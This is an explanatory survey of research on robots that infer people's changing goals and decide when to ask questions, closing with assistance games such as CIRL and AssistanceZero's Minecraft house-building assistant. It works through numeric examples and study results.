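The driving and cooking planners both assume that what they are learning stays fixed. People seem to allow for change when they infer goals from others' actions. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, an early Bayesian model by Baker and colleagues failed to match how people judge others' goals, but later versions that allowed for changing goals and for subgoals succeeded.

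The standard way to allow for changes is recursive Bayesian filtering, which Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, developed for people who steer an assistive robot and share control with it. Before each new action, the robot moves a little of its belief from every goal to the others:

belief in g before the action = Σ P(switch from g′ to g) × old belief in g′

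It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. The sum includes g itself, for the case in which the person doesn't switch.

If the robot assumes the goal is fixed, a builder who switches from a chair to a stool after ten chair parts has to fit ten stool parts before the robot considers the two equally likely again. If the robot instead allows a 5% chance of a switch before each part, and each part still favours the current goal by nine to one, its belief in the chair levels off at about 99.3%. The first stool part then lowers that belief to 65%, and the second to 16%. The drawback is that a single chair builder's mistake, grabbing one stool part, also lowers it to 65%.

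The filter adjusts the belief but doesn't record which earlier actions still matter. This is a weakness in cooking, where some of what a person fetched for the old dish may be useful for the new one. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with a robot that keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each a guess about which actions belong to the current goal. When the person does something new, the robot adds it to every subset and checks each one against a policy bank, a collection of known ways to make each dish. If no subset fits any dish, the robot concludes that the person has switched goals; otherwise, it assumes the goal may be unchanged.

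Suppose somebody has fetched lettuce, cucumber and nuts for a salad, and now reaches for chocolate chips. None of the 30 recipes is a salad with chocolate, so no recipe matches all of the person's actions, and the robot detects a change of goal.

The robot now has to find out which past actions still count. It ranks them by generality and drops the least general first, because an action that occurs in many dishes is more likely to be useful in the next. Here the ranking puts the wrong items first, since lettuce and cucumber each appear in 11 of the 30 recipes and nuts in only 6. The robot tries lettuce and cucumber with chocolate, which fits no dish, and then tries the other combinations in ranked order.

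| Past actions kept, with chocolate added | Dishes that fit |
|---|---|
| Lettuce, cucumber and nuts | 0 |
| Any other combination with lettuce or cucumber | 0 |
| Nuts | 2 parfaits |
| None | 7 oatmeals, parfaits and smoothies |

The ranking only sets the order of the search, so the robot still finds the nuts. On a long job the order matters more, because the number of subsets doubles with each action and the robot stops once it has three that fit.

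The robot then plans ahead for each subset, using the attractor fields that BALI later adopted, and adds up the results. Yogurt is in both parfaits that fit nuts and chocolate, and in five of the seven dishes that fit chocolate alone, so it scores 7. Oats and sugar also score 7, while water scores 4 and salt 2. The robot can fetch yogurt next without knowing which dessert the person wants. As in the 2026 planner, when the robot takes these widely useful steps, the steps left for the person reveal more about their goal.

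### How well it followed the switches

The researchers tested the method on three types of simulated human. One type kept a single goal. Another switched goals once, at a random moment, and made no mistakes. The third also switched once, but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. To test switches, the researchers ran three trials for each of the 870 ordered pairs of different recipes. These trials averaged 28.7 steps when the simulated human made no mistakes.

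With a fixed goal, the new method and recursive Bayesian filtering both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the session, earlier than the two methods designed for fixed goals. When the goal changed, the new method found it sooner than the filter and guessed correctly more often. It also kept extra steps low with all three types. The fixed-goal methods often missed the switch altogether, but they served mainly as reference points, and the test used the version of Critical Decision Points without history. Nobody has yet shown how the full 2026 planner performs when the goal changes.

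The filter may also have done worse for reasons unrelated to how it models goal switches. In the kitchen version, the robot using the filter chose the action most similar to the person's latest one, while the new method planned several steps ahead. A filter with the same planner would have been a cleaner test.

In a demonstration with a physical robot, a researcher began making a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt into the glass instead of the blender, and it then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. When it used recursive Bayesian filtering instead, the robot had trouble recognising the parfait until the final step.

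### A slip or a change of mind?

The robot can easily mistake a slip for a change of mind. If the salad maker meant to pick up the avocado but took the chocolate by accident, the robot sees the same action it would see if they had changed their goal, and its test doesn't account for mistakes.

Slips may even cause more of these clashes than real switches do. In a session of about 29 steps, the person takes about 14. At a 10% error rate, that means about 1.4 slips for every real switch. If each slip clashed with the current dish as plainly as a switch does, only about 42% of the clashes would come from a real switch. If the next action suits a dessert 90% of the time after a real switch and 10% of the time after a slip, seeing such an action would raise the probability of a switch to about 87%. The robot could wait for that evidence and respond one turn later, or it could ask.

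The robot can recover from some slips because it can reverse its decision. After the accidental chocolate, it might waste a turn on yogurt. When the person then fetches the avocado, neither of the robot's dessert subsets fits, so it detects a second "switch", searches the whole history again and finds that lettuce, cucumber, nuts and avocado make a salad. But if the person's next few actions suit both dishes, the robot will keep helping with a dessert nobody wants. The paper measures guesses and extra steps but not false alarms, so the good results with error-prone simulated humans don't show how often false alarms happened.

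Three other assumptions would be hard to keep in a real kitchen. The first is that the person and the robot take strict turns. The robot needs two to five seconds to choose each action, and in that time a person might do two things or stop to read a recipe. If the robot treats the person's pause as a turn, it may carry on with shared steps that the person was about to take.

The ban on repeated actions matters more, because the steering depends on it. With the ban, once the robot has fetched the tomatoes, the person has to do something else. Without it, the person could fetch more tomatoes or wash another bowl, and so keep taking uninformative steps indefinitely. Repetition can also be informative, since somebody who fetches a third onion is probably making a dish that needs several.

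The robot also needs a complete list of goals and a reasonably complete set of ways to reach them. Some cooks put chocolate in a stew, but a robot that didn't know this would conclude that a person doing so had given up on the stew. It would drop the vegetables from its list of relevant actions and start on a dessert. When the person returned to the vegetables, the robot would detect another change of goal, and it could keep detecting changes even though the person had wanted the same dish from the start.

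## Deciding which questions are worth the interruption

A robot that can't tell a slip from a change of mind could ask the person, but every question interrupts their work. Under BALI's rule, the robot weighs the interruption against its uncertainty about the current dish, without considering whether the answer will be useful again. For a robot that does many similar jobs, a disruptive question early on can be worth asking if the answer saves the person effort later.

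Earlier work limited questions in simpler ways. One approach gave the robot a fixed annoyance budget. Each preference question used part of it, and the robot had to learn as much as it could without exceeding the total. CommPlan (Unhelkar et al., 2020) used a learned model of the person to choose between acting and communicating.

### One lesson, several tasks

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner for a robot arm and a person handling a known sequence of objects, such as items on a conveyor belt that belong in different bins. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to teach it a new one, ask how they want the object handled, or leave the object to them. COIL gives each option a penalty on the same scale and looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty over the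 whole sequence.

It does this by treating the sequence as a facility-location problem, a standard problem in operations research. A company wants to decide which warehouses to open so that it can serve all its customers as cheaply as possible:

total cost = Σ cost of opening each chosen warehouse + Σ cheapest cost of serving each customer

In COIL, the tasks are the customers and the possible actions are the warehouses. Teaching the robot to pick up mugs takes a lot of effort at first but little for each later mug, whereas asking the person to pack a mug takes care of only that one.

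Suppose the next four objects are a mug, a lemon and two more mugs, and the robot knows which bin each belongs in. The medium-cost setting of the paper's simulations assigns a cost of 100 to a lesson, 80 to each object the person packs and 10 to each object the robot packs. A failed attempt adds 100, so trying the mug skill on a lemon has a total cost of 110.

| Action | Cost to open | First mug | Lemon | Second mug | Third mug |
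|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person packs the first mug | 80 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Person packs the lemon | 80 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Person teaches the mug skill | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Person teaches the lemon skill | 100 | – | 10 | 110 | 110 |

If the person packs everything, the total is 320. If they teach both skills, it is 240. The total is lowest, at 210, if they teach the mug skill and pack the lemon themselves. The lesson raises the figure for the first mug from 80 to 110 but lowers it by 70 for each of the other two.

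Checking every combination of actions is slow when the sequence is long, so COIL uses an approximation. It repeatedly chooses the action with the lowest cost per task served. It chooses the mug lesson first, because its cost is 130 for three mugs, or about 43 each, and then assigns the lemon to the person. In the worst case, the approximation can produce a plan with several times the cost of the best one. In the paper's tests, its plans stayed close to the best, and it was much faster than an exact solver, especially on long sequences.

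### When the robot doesn't know the preference

If the robot isn't sure where the person wants an object, COIL first works out the cost J of the best plan based on its present belief. It then imagines each possible answer θ, plans again as if it had heard that answer, and averages the resulting costs. The robot asks if

cost of the question + Σ b(θ) × J(θ) ≤ J

where b(θ) is the robot's probability for each answer.

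Suppose the robot can already pick up mugs, three are coming, and two bins are equally likely to be the right one. The penalty is 20 for asking a question and 100 for putting a mug in the wrong bin. If the robot guesses, each mug adds 10 plus an expected 50, for a total of 180. If it asks, the total is 20 + 30 = 50, so it asks. Now suppose there is a single lemon, which could also go in either of two bins. The robot would leave the lemon to the person whatever the answer, so asking would only raise the total penalty from 80 to 100. Both questions have an information gain of 1 bit, because each answer would settle an even choice between two bins, but only the answer about the mugs would change what the robot does.

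COIL also estimates how likely a lesson is to work, and lowers that estimate after a failure. Suppose the estimate is two-thirds and four mugs are coming. The expected total cost is 273 with a lesson and 320 if the person packs all four, so the robot asks to be taught. If the lesson fails, the estimate might drop to one-half. For the remaining three mugs, the expected cost would then be 280 with another lesson and 240 if the person packs them, so the robot would not ask again. If it had kept its estimate at two-thirds, it would expect another lesson to bring the cost to 230, and would ask for the same lesson again.

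### COIL's results

Vats and colleagues compared COIL with other methods in two simulations, a grid world with 15 objects per sequence and a robot arm that put away 30. C-ADL plans its lessons ahead much as COIL does, but asks about a preference whenever its confidence in that preference is below 80%. The information-gain method weighs the expected information from a question against the cost of asking. Both simulations represented the human only as a set of costs and hidden preferences.

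| Simulation | Cost of a lesson | COIL | C-ADL | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 50 | 631 | 631 | 631 |
| Grid world | 100 | 840 | 893 | 974 |
| Grid world | 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 1,310 |
| Robot arm | 50 | 1,519 | 1,705 | 2,403 |
| Robot arm | 100 | 1,722 | 1,990 | 3,839 |
| Robot arm | 200 | 2,099 | 2,644 | 2,528 |

The three-way tie in the first row comes from the chosen costs. For an object that appears only once, a lesson, a preference question and the robot's own work cost 50 + 20 + 10 = 80, the same as leaving the object to the person. When lessons cost 100, COIL and C-ADL asked for about the same number of lessons in the grid world, but COIL asked 4.1 preference questions per sequence and C-ADL asked 6.9. Those extra questions account for almost all of the difference between the two. When lessons cost 200, COIL's lead over C-ADL was not statistically significant.

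The robot arm's gripper was too narrow for mugs, so every mug lesson failed. A version of COIL that didn't learn from these failures had total costs of 1,630, 1,940 and 2,495 at the three lesson-cost settings. Between 60% and 81% of COIL's lead over C-ADL therefore came from giving up on mug lessons, and the rest came from better planning of questions and lessons.

The physical test used a robot arm and conveyor but no study participants, and a pretrained policy gave the demonstrations. Across four sequences of 20 objects, the average cost was 870 for COIL and 1,075 for C-ADL. COIL asked 1.5 preference questions per sequence, compared with 14 for C-ADL, but it also left more objects to the person (12.25 compared with 9.75).

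Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much effort a question takes. The simulations set the cost of a question at 20, and COIL's plans had a 19% lower total cost. Had a question cost less than about 4, the same actions would have given C-ADL the lower total. That threshold is about a twelfth of the cost of packing an object, which was 50 in this test, and saying "the blue bin" may well take less effort than that. COIL would have planned differently if given a lower question cost, but somebody has to find out what the right value is.

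In a fifth sequence, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface confused the camera. After one failed lesson, COIL left all the mugs to the person, while C-ADL kept asking for the lesson. Even so, COIL's total of 1,280 was higher than the 1,000 it would have been if the person had packed everything from the start.

COIL needs the whole sequence of tasks in advance, and it assumes that preferences don't change. Its simulated people also did whatever the robot asked.

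### Will the person agree to help?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a robot called MICoBot for people who may say no. The person and the robot share a list of steps, and either can propose who does what. MICoBot looks for the division of steps with the lowest total cost, using

cost if the person does a step = α × person's time / p

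cost if the robot does it = robot's expected time, including time lost to failures

Here α (alpha) is how much more the person's time is worth than the robot's, and p is the estimated chance that the person will agree. In the physical trials, α was 10.

Suppose a person can fold down a box flap in 6 seconds, while the robot is expected to take 100. With p at 0.8, the person's cost is 75, which is less than the robot's 100, so the robot asks for help. With p at 0.5, the person's cost rises to 120, so the robot folds the flap itself. If the robot can't do a step, it has to ask regardless of the person's cost.

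Dividing by p makes sense if the robot keeps asking until the person agrees, because someone who accepts half of all requests must be asked twice on average. But the formula counts the person's full working time for every refusal, even though saying no takes only a moment. This makes the robot ask unwilling people less often than the lost time would justify.

A language model estimates p from the conversation so far. In one trial, the estimate fell to 0.05 after the participant refused two requests in a row. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the participant agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The cost of asking for the same step differs by a factor of 16 between those two estimates. Remarks such as "thank you" also raised the estimate.

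Yu and colleagues compared a sample of 33 estimates of p with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, and the average difference was 0.11. This shows that the estimate follows the person's record, but not how well it predicts their next answer.

In the user study, eighteen people sat on a couch in a mock apartment, free to do their own work, while a mobile robot worked on the other side of a coffee table. Each person did one of three jobs: opening a package and pouring it into a bowl, assembling a toy car, or packing a gift box. They did it once with MICoBot and once with a language model that divided up the steps by itself, and the order of the two was random.

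| Measure | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
| Steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Requests for help per trial | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Requests accepted at first | 55% | 70% |
| Requests accepted after negotiation | 86% | 75% |
| Participants who preferred it | 14 | 4 |

The language model mostly failed because it assigned the robot steps the robot couldn't do, such as putting the lid on the gift box. MICoBot had learned in simulation which steps the robot was likely to fail at. That knowledge probably explains more of its success than its estimate of the person's willingness. When Yu and colleagues removed that estimate in a simulated version of the package job, the robot and simulated human finished 50 of 80 trials instead of 51. The simulated human did 28% of the steps instead of 25%, so the estimate may spare people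 a little work. When Yu and colleagues stopped the robot from starting conversations, the pair finished 4 of 80 trials.

The acceptance rates show that a refusal isn't always a sign of unwillingness. One participant refused to cut the package open and wanted the robot to do it, because they didn't know what the robot could do. When the robot said it couldn't cut the package but offered to fetch the scissors, the participant agreed to do the cutting. A robot that counts such a refusal as reluctance in its estimate would ask less often instead of explaining what it can do.

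A higher acceptance rate can also mean that the robot has worn people down. A trial ended if the person twice refused a step the robot couldn't do, and study participants may have given in more readily than they would at home. Still, they rated their satisfaction at 3.6 out of 5 with MICoBot and 2.6 with the language model, so the extra requests didn't spoil the experience.

### Will the help make a difference?

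A person's help may not improve a robot's situation, even when they are willing to give it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that explores difficult ground while a remote operator watches on a map. When the robot gets stuck, the operator can place a waypoint to guide it out. But an inexperienced operator may choose a bad waypoint, or the robot may be about to free itself anyway.

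Jiang and colleagues' robot learns a rule for sending alerts. It also learns to predict how much progress it will make by itself and how much will follow if a person steps in. The team trained it on records of 134 simulated runs, adding interventions modelled on how 27 people had guided a robot in an earlier study. The rule takes recent events into account, but it stays fixed after training and doesn't keep learning about the operator, which the team leaves for future work.

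During training, the robot earned 1 point for a moment of ordinary progress and 6 to 11 points for an alert that led to a useful intervention. This could teach a robot to ask for help just before it would have succeeded anyway. To check whether the interventions mattered, the team replayed 40 simulated moments with and without them. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more when the person stepped in.

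Twenty people, most of them new to the work, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three sessions of ten minutes each. They also had to check pictures of objects the robot had found. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent one whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, it used the learned rule.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
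|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People explored significantly more ground and reported significantly less workload with the learned rule than in either of the other sessions. Trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of the alerts did not differ significantly. Workload was highest when the robot never interrupted, because people had to keep checking on it while they looked at the pictures.

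### A daily limit on questions

A household robot has months to get to know somebody, so it can spread its questions over many days. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a daily budget of questions. Each simulated day has twelve one-hour steps, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. At each step, the robot watches the person start an activity, guesses what they intend to do and what help they need, and may ask about either before it acts. Once it has used up its questions, it has to act on its best guess.

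Each question takes a moment of the person's attention and leaves the robot with one fewer to ask later. If the robot uses its last question at ten in the morning, it has to guess for the rest of the day. The robot takes into account how many questions it has left, so it can learn to save some.

He and colleagues tried several ways of deciding when to ask. The main one uses reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

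| Decision | Question was needed | Question was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − cost of asking | −cost of asking |
| Act without asking | −1 | 1 |

Another version asks a question when its estimated need for one exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for a mistake is five times the penalty for asking, the threshold is 20%.

To compare the versions, the paper uses a measure called Clarification Utility:

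utility = share of steps with correct help / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. To score higher, a robot that asks one question every four steps has to be right more than 75% of the time, and one that asks every two steps has to be right more than 90% of the time. The score therefore penalizes a question about as much as an extra step of work. COIL's simulations set the penalty for a preference question at a quarter of the penalty for a task done by the person, so the same robot could seem to ask a reasonable number of questions by one standard and too many by the other.

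The versions that asked questions generally identified both the person's intention and the help they needed more accurately than versions that never asked. The gap was clearer in the harder setting, where the robot had no written description of what the person was doing. More questions didn't always bring better help. A version that relied on two worked examples in its prompt asked most often, and it was good at identifying the help needed but worse at identifying the person's intention. The version trained by reinforcement learning and the one with the cost threshold did well at both with fewer questions. They often asked a lot at first and less as they learned about the person.

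All ten humans were simulated. Each had a written profile with personality traits. The language model Llama-3.1-8B generated each person's hourly activities from the profile, the time of day, the surroundings and the person's past activities. Recorded human movements animated their bodies in a virtual home. When the robot asked a question, the simulated human answered truthfully from its hidden plan.

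The simulated humans imitated people's routines fairly well. In earlier tests, real people recognised the same simulated human across different activities 76% of the time, and the simulated intentions resembled those of real people with matching profiles. But those tests didn't cover how people react to a robot's questions, and the simulated humans never misunderstood a question, grew tired of answering or told the robot to decide for itself. The budget and the penalty for asking stand in for these reactions, and the researchers set both.

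### During the task or afterwards

When a question can wait, the robot has to decide when to ask it. If someone is drinking from a mug, the robot could ask straight away whether the mug is theirs, or wait until they have finished. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options in a system that learns about people's belongings through smart glasses. The robot sees what the wearer sees and asks what it can't tell from an object's appearance, such as who owns it, what they use it for and where they keep it.

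EgoAsk starts from chores the robot might do later and works out what personal knowledge each would require. To fetch a drink, for example, it may need to know which cup the person uses for water. It drops questions whose answers it already has and scores the rest:

value = relevance to the current activity × usefulness for later help

A language model gives each part a score of 0, 1 or 2. While the person drinks from a cup, a question about what they usually drink from it could score 2 × 2 = 4. A question about where the cup belongs might score 1 × 2 = 2, so the robot would ask it later. A question unrelated to the current activity scores 0 no matter how useful the answer would be, and the robot puts it off.

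Eighteen people put away household objects in a simulated home, five objects in each of three rounds. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished tidying. In the third, it asked while they tidied. The order of the rounds varied. In both rounds with questions, the robot looked for the same kinds of information and asked at most three questions per object.

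The three rounds did not differ significantly in overall workload, but they required different kinds of effort. When the robot asked the questions, people had less trouble keeping track of what it still had to learn. When it asked during the tidying, they also had less need to recall what they had been doing with each object.

Eleven of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task first, even though some participants said the questions interrupted them. In interviews, people said they could answer using the objects in front of them and what they were doing at the time. Someone holding a mug, for example, doesn't have to work out which mug the robot means or remember why they put it on a particular shelf. Others preferred to finish the job and answer everything afterwards.

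The study may understate how much easier it is to answer on the spot. In the round with questions afterwards, the objects stayed where people had put them, and only minutes had passed. At home, the robot might ask in the evening about a mug that has been in the dishwasher since breakfast. On the other hand, the objects weren't the participants' own, so they had to make up some of their habits as they went along. They also tidied at their own pace and could safely stop to answer, whereas someone frying an egg might prefer the question to wait.

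## Building a house whose plan only the human knows

BALI and COIL each have a separate rule for when to ask a question. In an assistance game, the robot decides whether to ask in the same way as it decides everything else. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at each step:

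R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ (theta) is the human's objective, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a belief over the possible values of θ and updates it as the human acts. Knowing θ better can help the robot earn more of the shared reward, though it gets no reward for learning θ itself.

### Build, ask or hold back

Suppose a robot is helping someone put a roof on a model house. The roof is either flat or pitched. The robot has two turns, and the human makes one move in between. Fitting a correct piece earns 1 point, and fitting a wrong one loses 2 points because somebody has to take it off. On its first turn, the robot can fit a piece, ask which roof the person wants, or do nothing. The table gives the expected total over both turns, assuming the human answers correctly.

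| Situation | Build now | Ask | Do nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds; the human's next move will reveal the roof; asking costs 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | **1** |
| Even odds; the next move reveals nothing; asking costs 0.2 | −0.5 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Even odds; the next move reveals nothing; asking costs 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | **0** |
| 95% sure; the next move reveals nothing; asking costs 0.2 | **1.7** | 0.8 | 0.85 |

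In the first row, a guess loses half a point on average, and the robot then earns 1 point on its second turn because it has seen the human's move, so it does better to watch first. In the second row, the robot would learn nothing by watching, so it asks. In the third, asking would lose more points than the answer would gain, so the robot waits and leaves the roof to the human. In the last, it is sure enough to build immediately.

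The robot makes all four decisions by adding up points, so it needs no entropy threshold or bonus for information. As with COIL, somebody still has to set the penalty for asking a question. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a simulated block-building task, where a helper that infers the goal late has little time left to help, but one that commits early to the wrong goal can incur a large penalty.

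The human also has a reason to think about what their moves reveal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, for a combined total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 at first, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. Choosing one of each violates the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them.

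Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot's belief about θ is all it needs to remember from the past. However, the solution assumes that both partners follow the computed strategies, an assumption the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality".

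### The Minecraft task

Earlier work on assistance games used small grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person can see the plan, which appears as a transparent overlay.

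At each step, a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The plans come from houses that people designed in an earlier study, with separate houses for training and testing. Some jobs, such as digging out a foundation after the person has outlined it, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

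Neither partner can speak, so the assistant can learn the plan only by watching the person build, or by building something itself and seeing whether the person removes it.

### Predicting the house and searching ahead

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an assistant's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variants built only 7% of the house.

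AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, with a neural network that reads the history of the session and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

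The block probabilities serve as the assistant's belief about the plan. If the network gives an empty location an 80% chance of staying empty and a 20% chance of holding a brick, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The network predicts each location separately, so it can't directly represent "either the whole top row belongs there or none of it does". But it makes new predictions after every move. In one session, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others.

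To choose an action, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising futures in more depth than poor ones. It imagines an action of its own, draws a likely human reply from the network's predictions and estimates the reward from the predicted house. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, and the network estimates the reward from there. At each point, it tries the action with the highest score:

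score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average result so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and P is the network's probability for the action. N is the number of tries from this point, n is the number of tries of this action, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose N is 16 and c is 1. An action with a Q of 0.6 and a P of 0.5 that the search has tried nine times scores 0.8. A second action with a Q of 0.4 and a P of 0.3 that it has tried once scores 1.0, so the search tries the second action next.

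During training, the network learns to choose the actions that the search favoured. It also learns to predict the true plan, the human's actions and the reward from the recorded sessions. Once trained, the assistant built 27% of the house with or without searching, so the search was useful mainly for training. Memory remained important, since a version without it made slightly more errors than useful contributions in a smaller test.

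### Choosing a simulated human

The assistant trained only with simulated humans, so the accuracy of its partner model depends on how closely those simulations resemble people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans, six of which learned from recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The person built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The helper did not see the plan and communicated only through actions.

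Two simulated humans learned only to build efficiently. One used PPO with some randomness, which approximates noisily rational choice, and the other used AlphaZero. Three imitated the recordings, one using the solo sessions, one the sessions with help, and one both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitator's probabilities and searches for actions that also earn reward. For the imitation and piKL types, the table shows the versions that used all the recordings.

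| Simulated human | Prediction error for people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is cross entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's action. With natural logarithms, 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The imitator predicted single actions best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model was almost as accurate and built at nearly a human pace, partly because the researchers considered building speed when choosing the model's balance between imitation and reward.

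Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models performed best overall, and those trained with the two models that had learned only to build efficiently performed worst. The researchers used the piKL model in the table for the rest of their experiments.

The researchers used this simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with two other assistants over 1,000 sessions. One had learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The other started from the same training, then learned to imitate the experienced player.

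| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the experienced player | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 66 actions, or 27%. It had trained with this same simulated human, which gave it an advantage. The imitating assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from and might have done better with more.

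### If people don't play the optimal strategy

The main objection to assistance games is that the solution is only as good as the human policy it assumes. An assistant that assumes a perfect teacher will misread someone who is just building a house. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that an accurate human model is essential, so they base theirs on recordings of people instead of assuming optimal play, then test the assistant on different people. The piKL human model plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't deliberately teach, although it may imitate some teaching from the recordings.

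Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human who couldn't see the plan. The order of these four rounds varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. With AssistanceZero, they placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

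A partner model based on five people was good enough to help sixteen others build unfamiliar houses. The study doesn't show how much the choice of simulated human mattered, because participants never met an assistant trained with a different one. Researchers have made that comparison more directly in the video game Overcooked. The study also measured blocks rather than time. AssistanceZero has no explicit check for whether the person it is helping behaves like its simulated human.

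In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue that a robot should expect people to teach. They work through an example mathematically, without participants. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one each, the human first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

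A robot that takes the human's move literally assumes that they act as if alone. Someone who wants A always starts at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If b is the robot's initial belief in A, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.2, the robot's belief rises only to one-third, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot is sure they want B and completes it, so the human gets B either way.

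A robot that expects signals reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. This lets the human get either shape, but it can backfire with someone who isn't signalling. With b at 0.2, the average rewards are:

| Robot | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the move literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expects a signal | 1.2 | 2.0 |

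In this task, expecting signals helps the robot only if more than half of people choose their move with the robot in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. That is a good reason to prefer such a robot when people have time to learn how it reacts, but a weaker one when it does a single job with a stranger.

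In principle, the two partners could learn each other's signals over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The human's algorithm changes its plan only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. But the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, so the original objection still applies.

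### What spoken questions could add

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the walls need another row of 20 blocks. If it guesses and builds the row, its expected reward is zero. If it could ask, it would build the row only after a "yes", which would earn it 10 points on average, minus the penalty for asking. It could instead place one block and see whether the person breaks it. But if the block stays, the person may agree with it or may just be busy on the far side of the house. Asking would settle this, and could also establish the shape of the roof before anybody starts building it.

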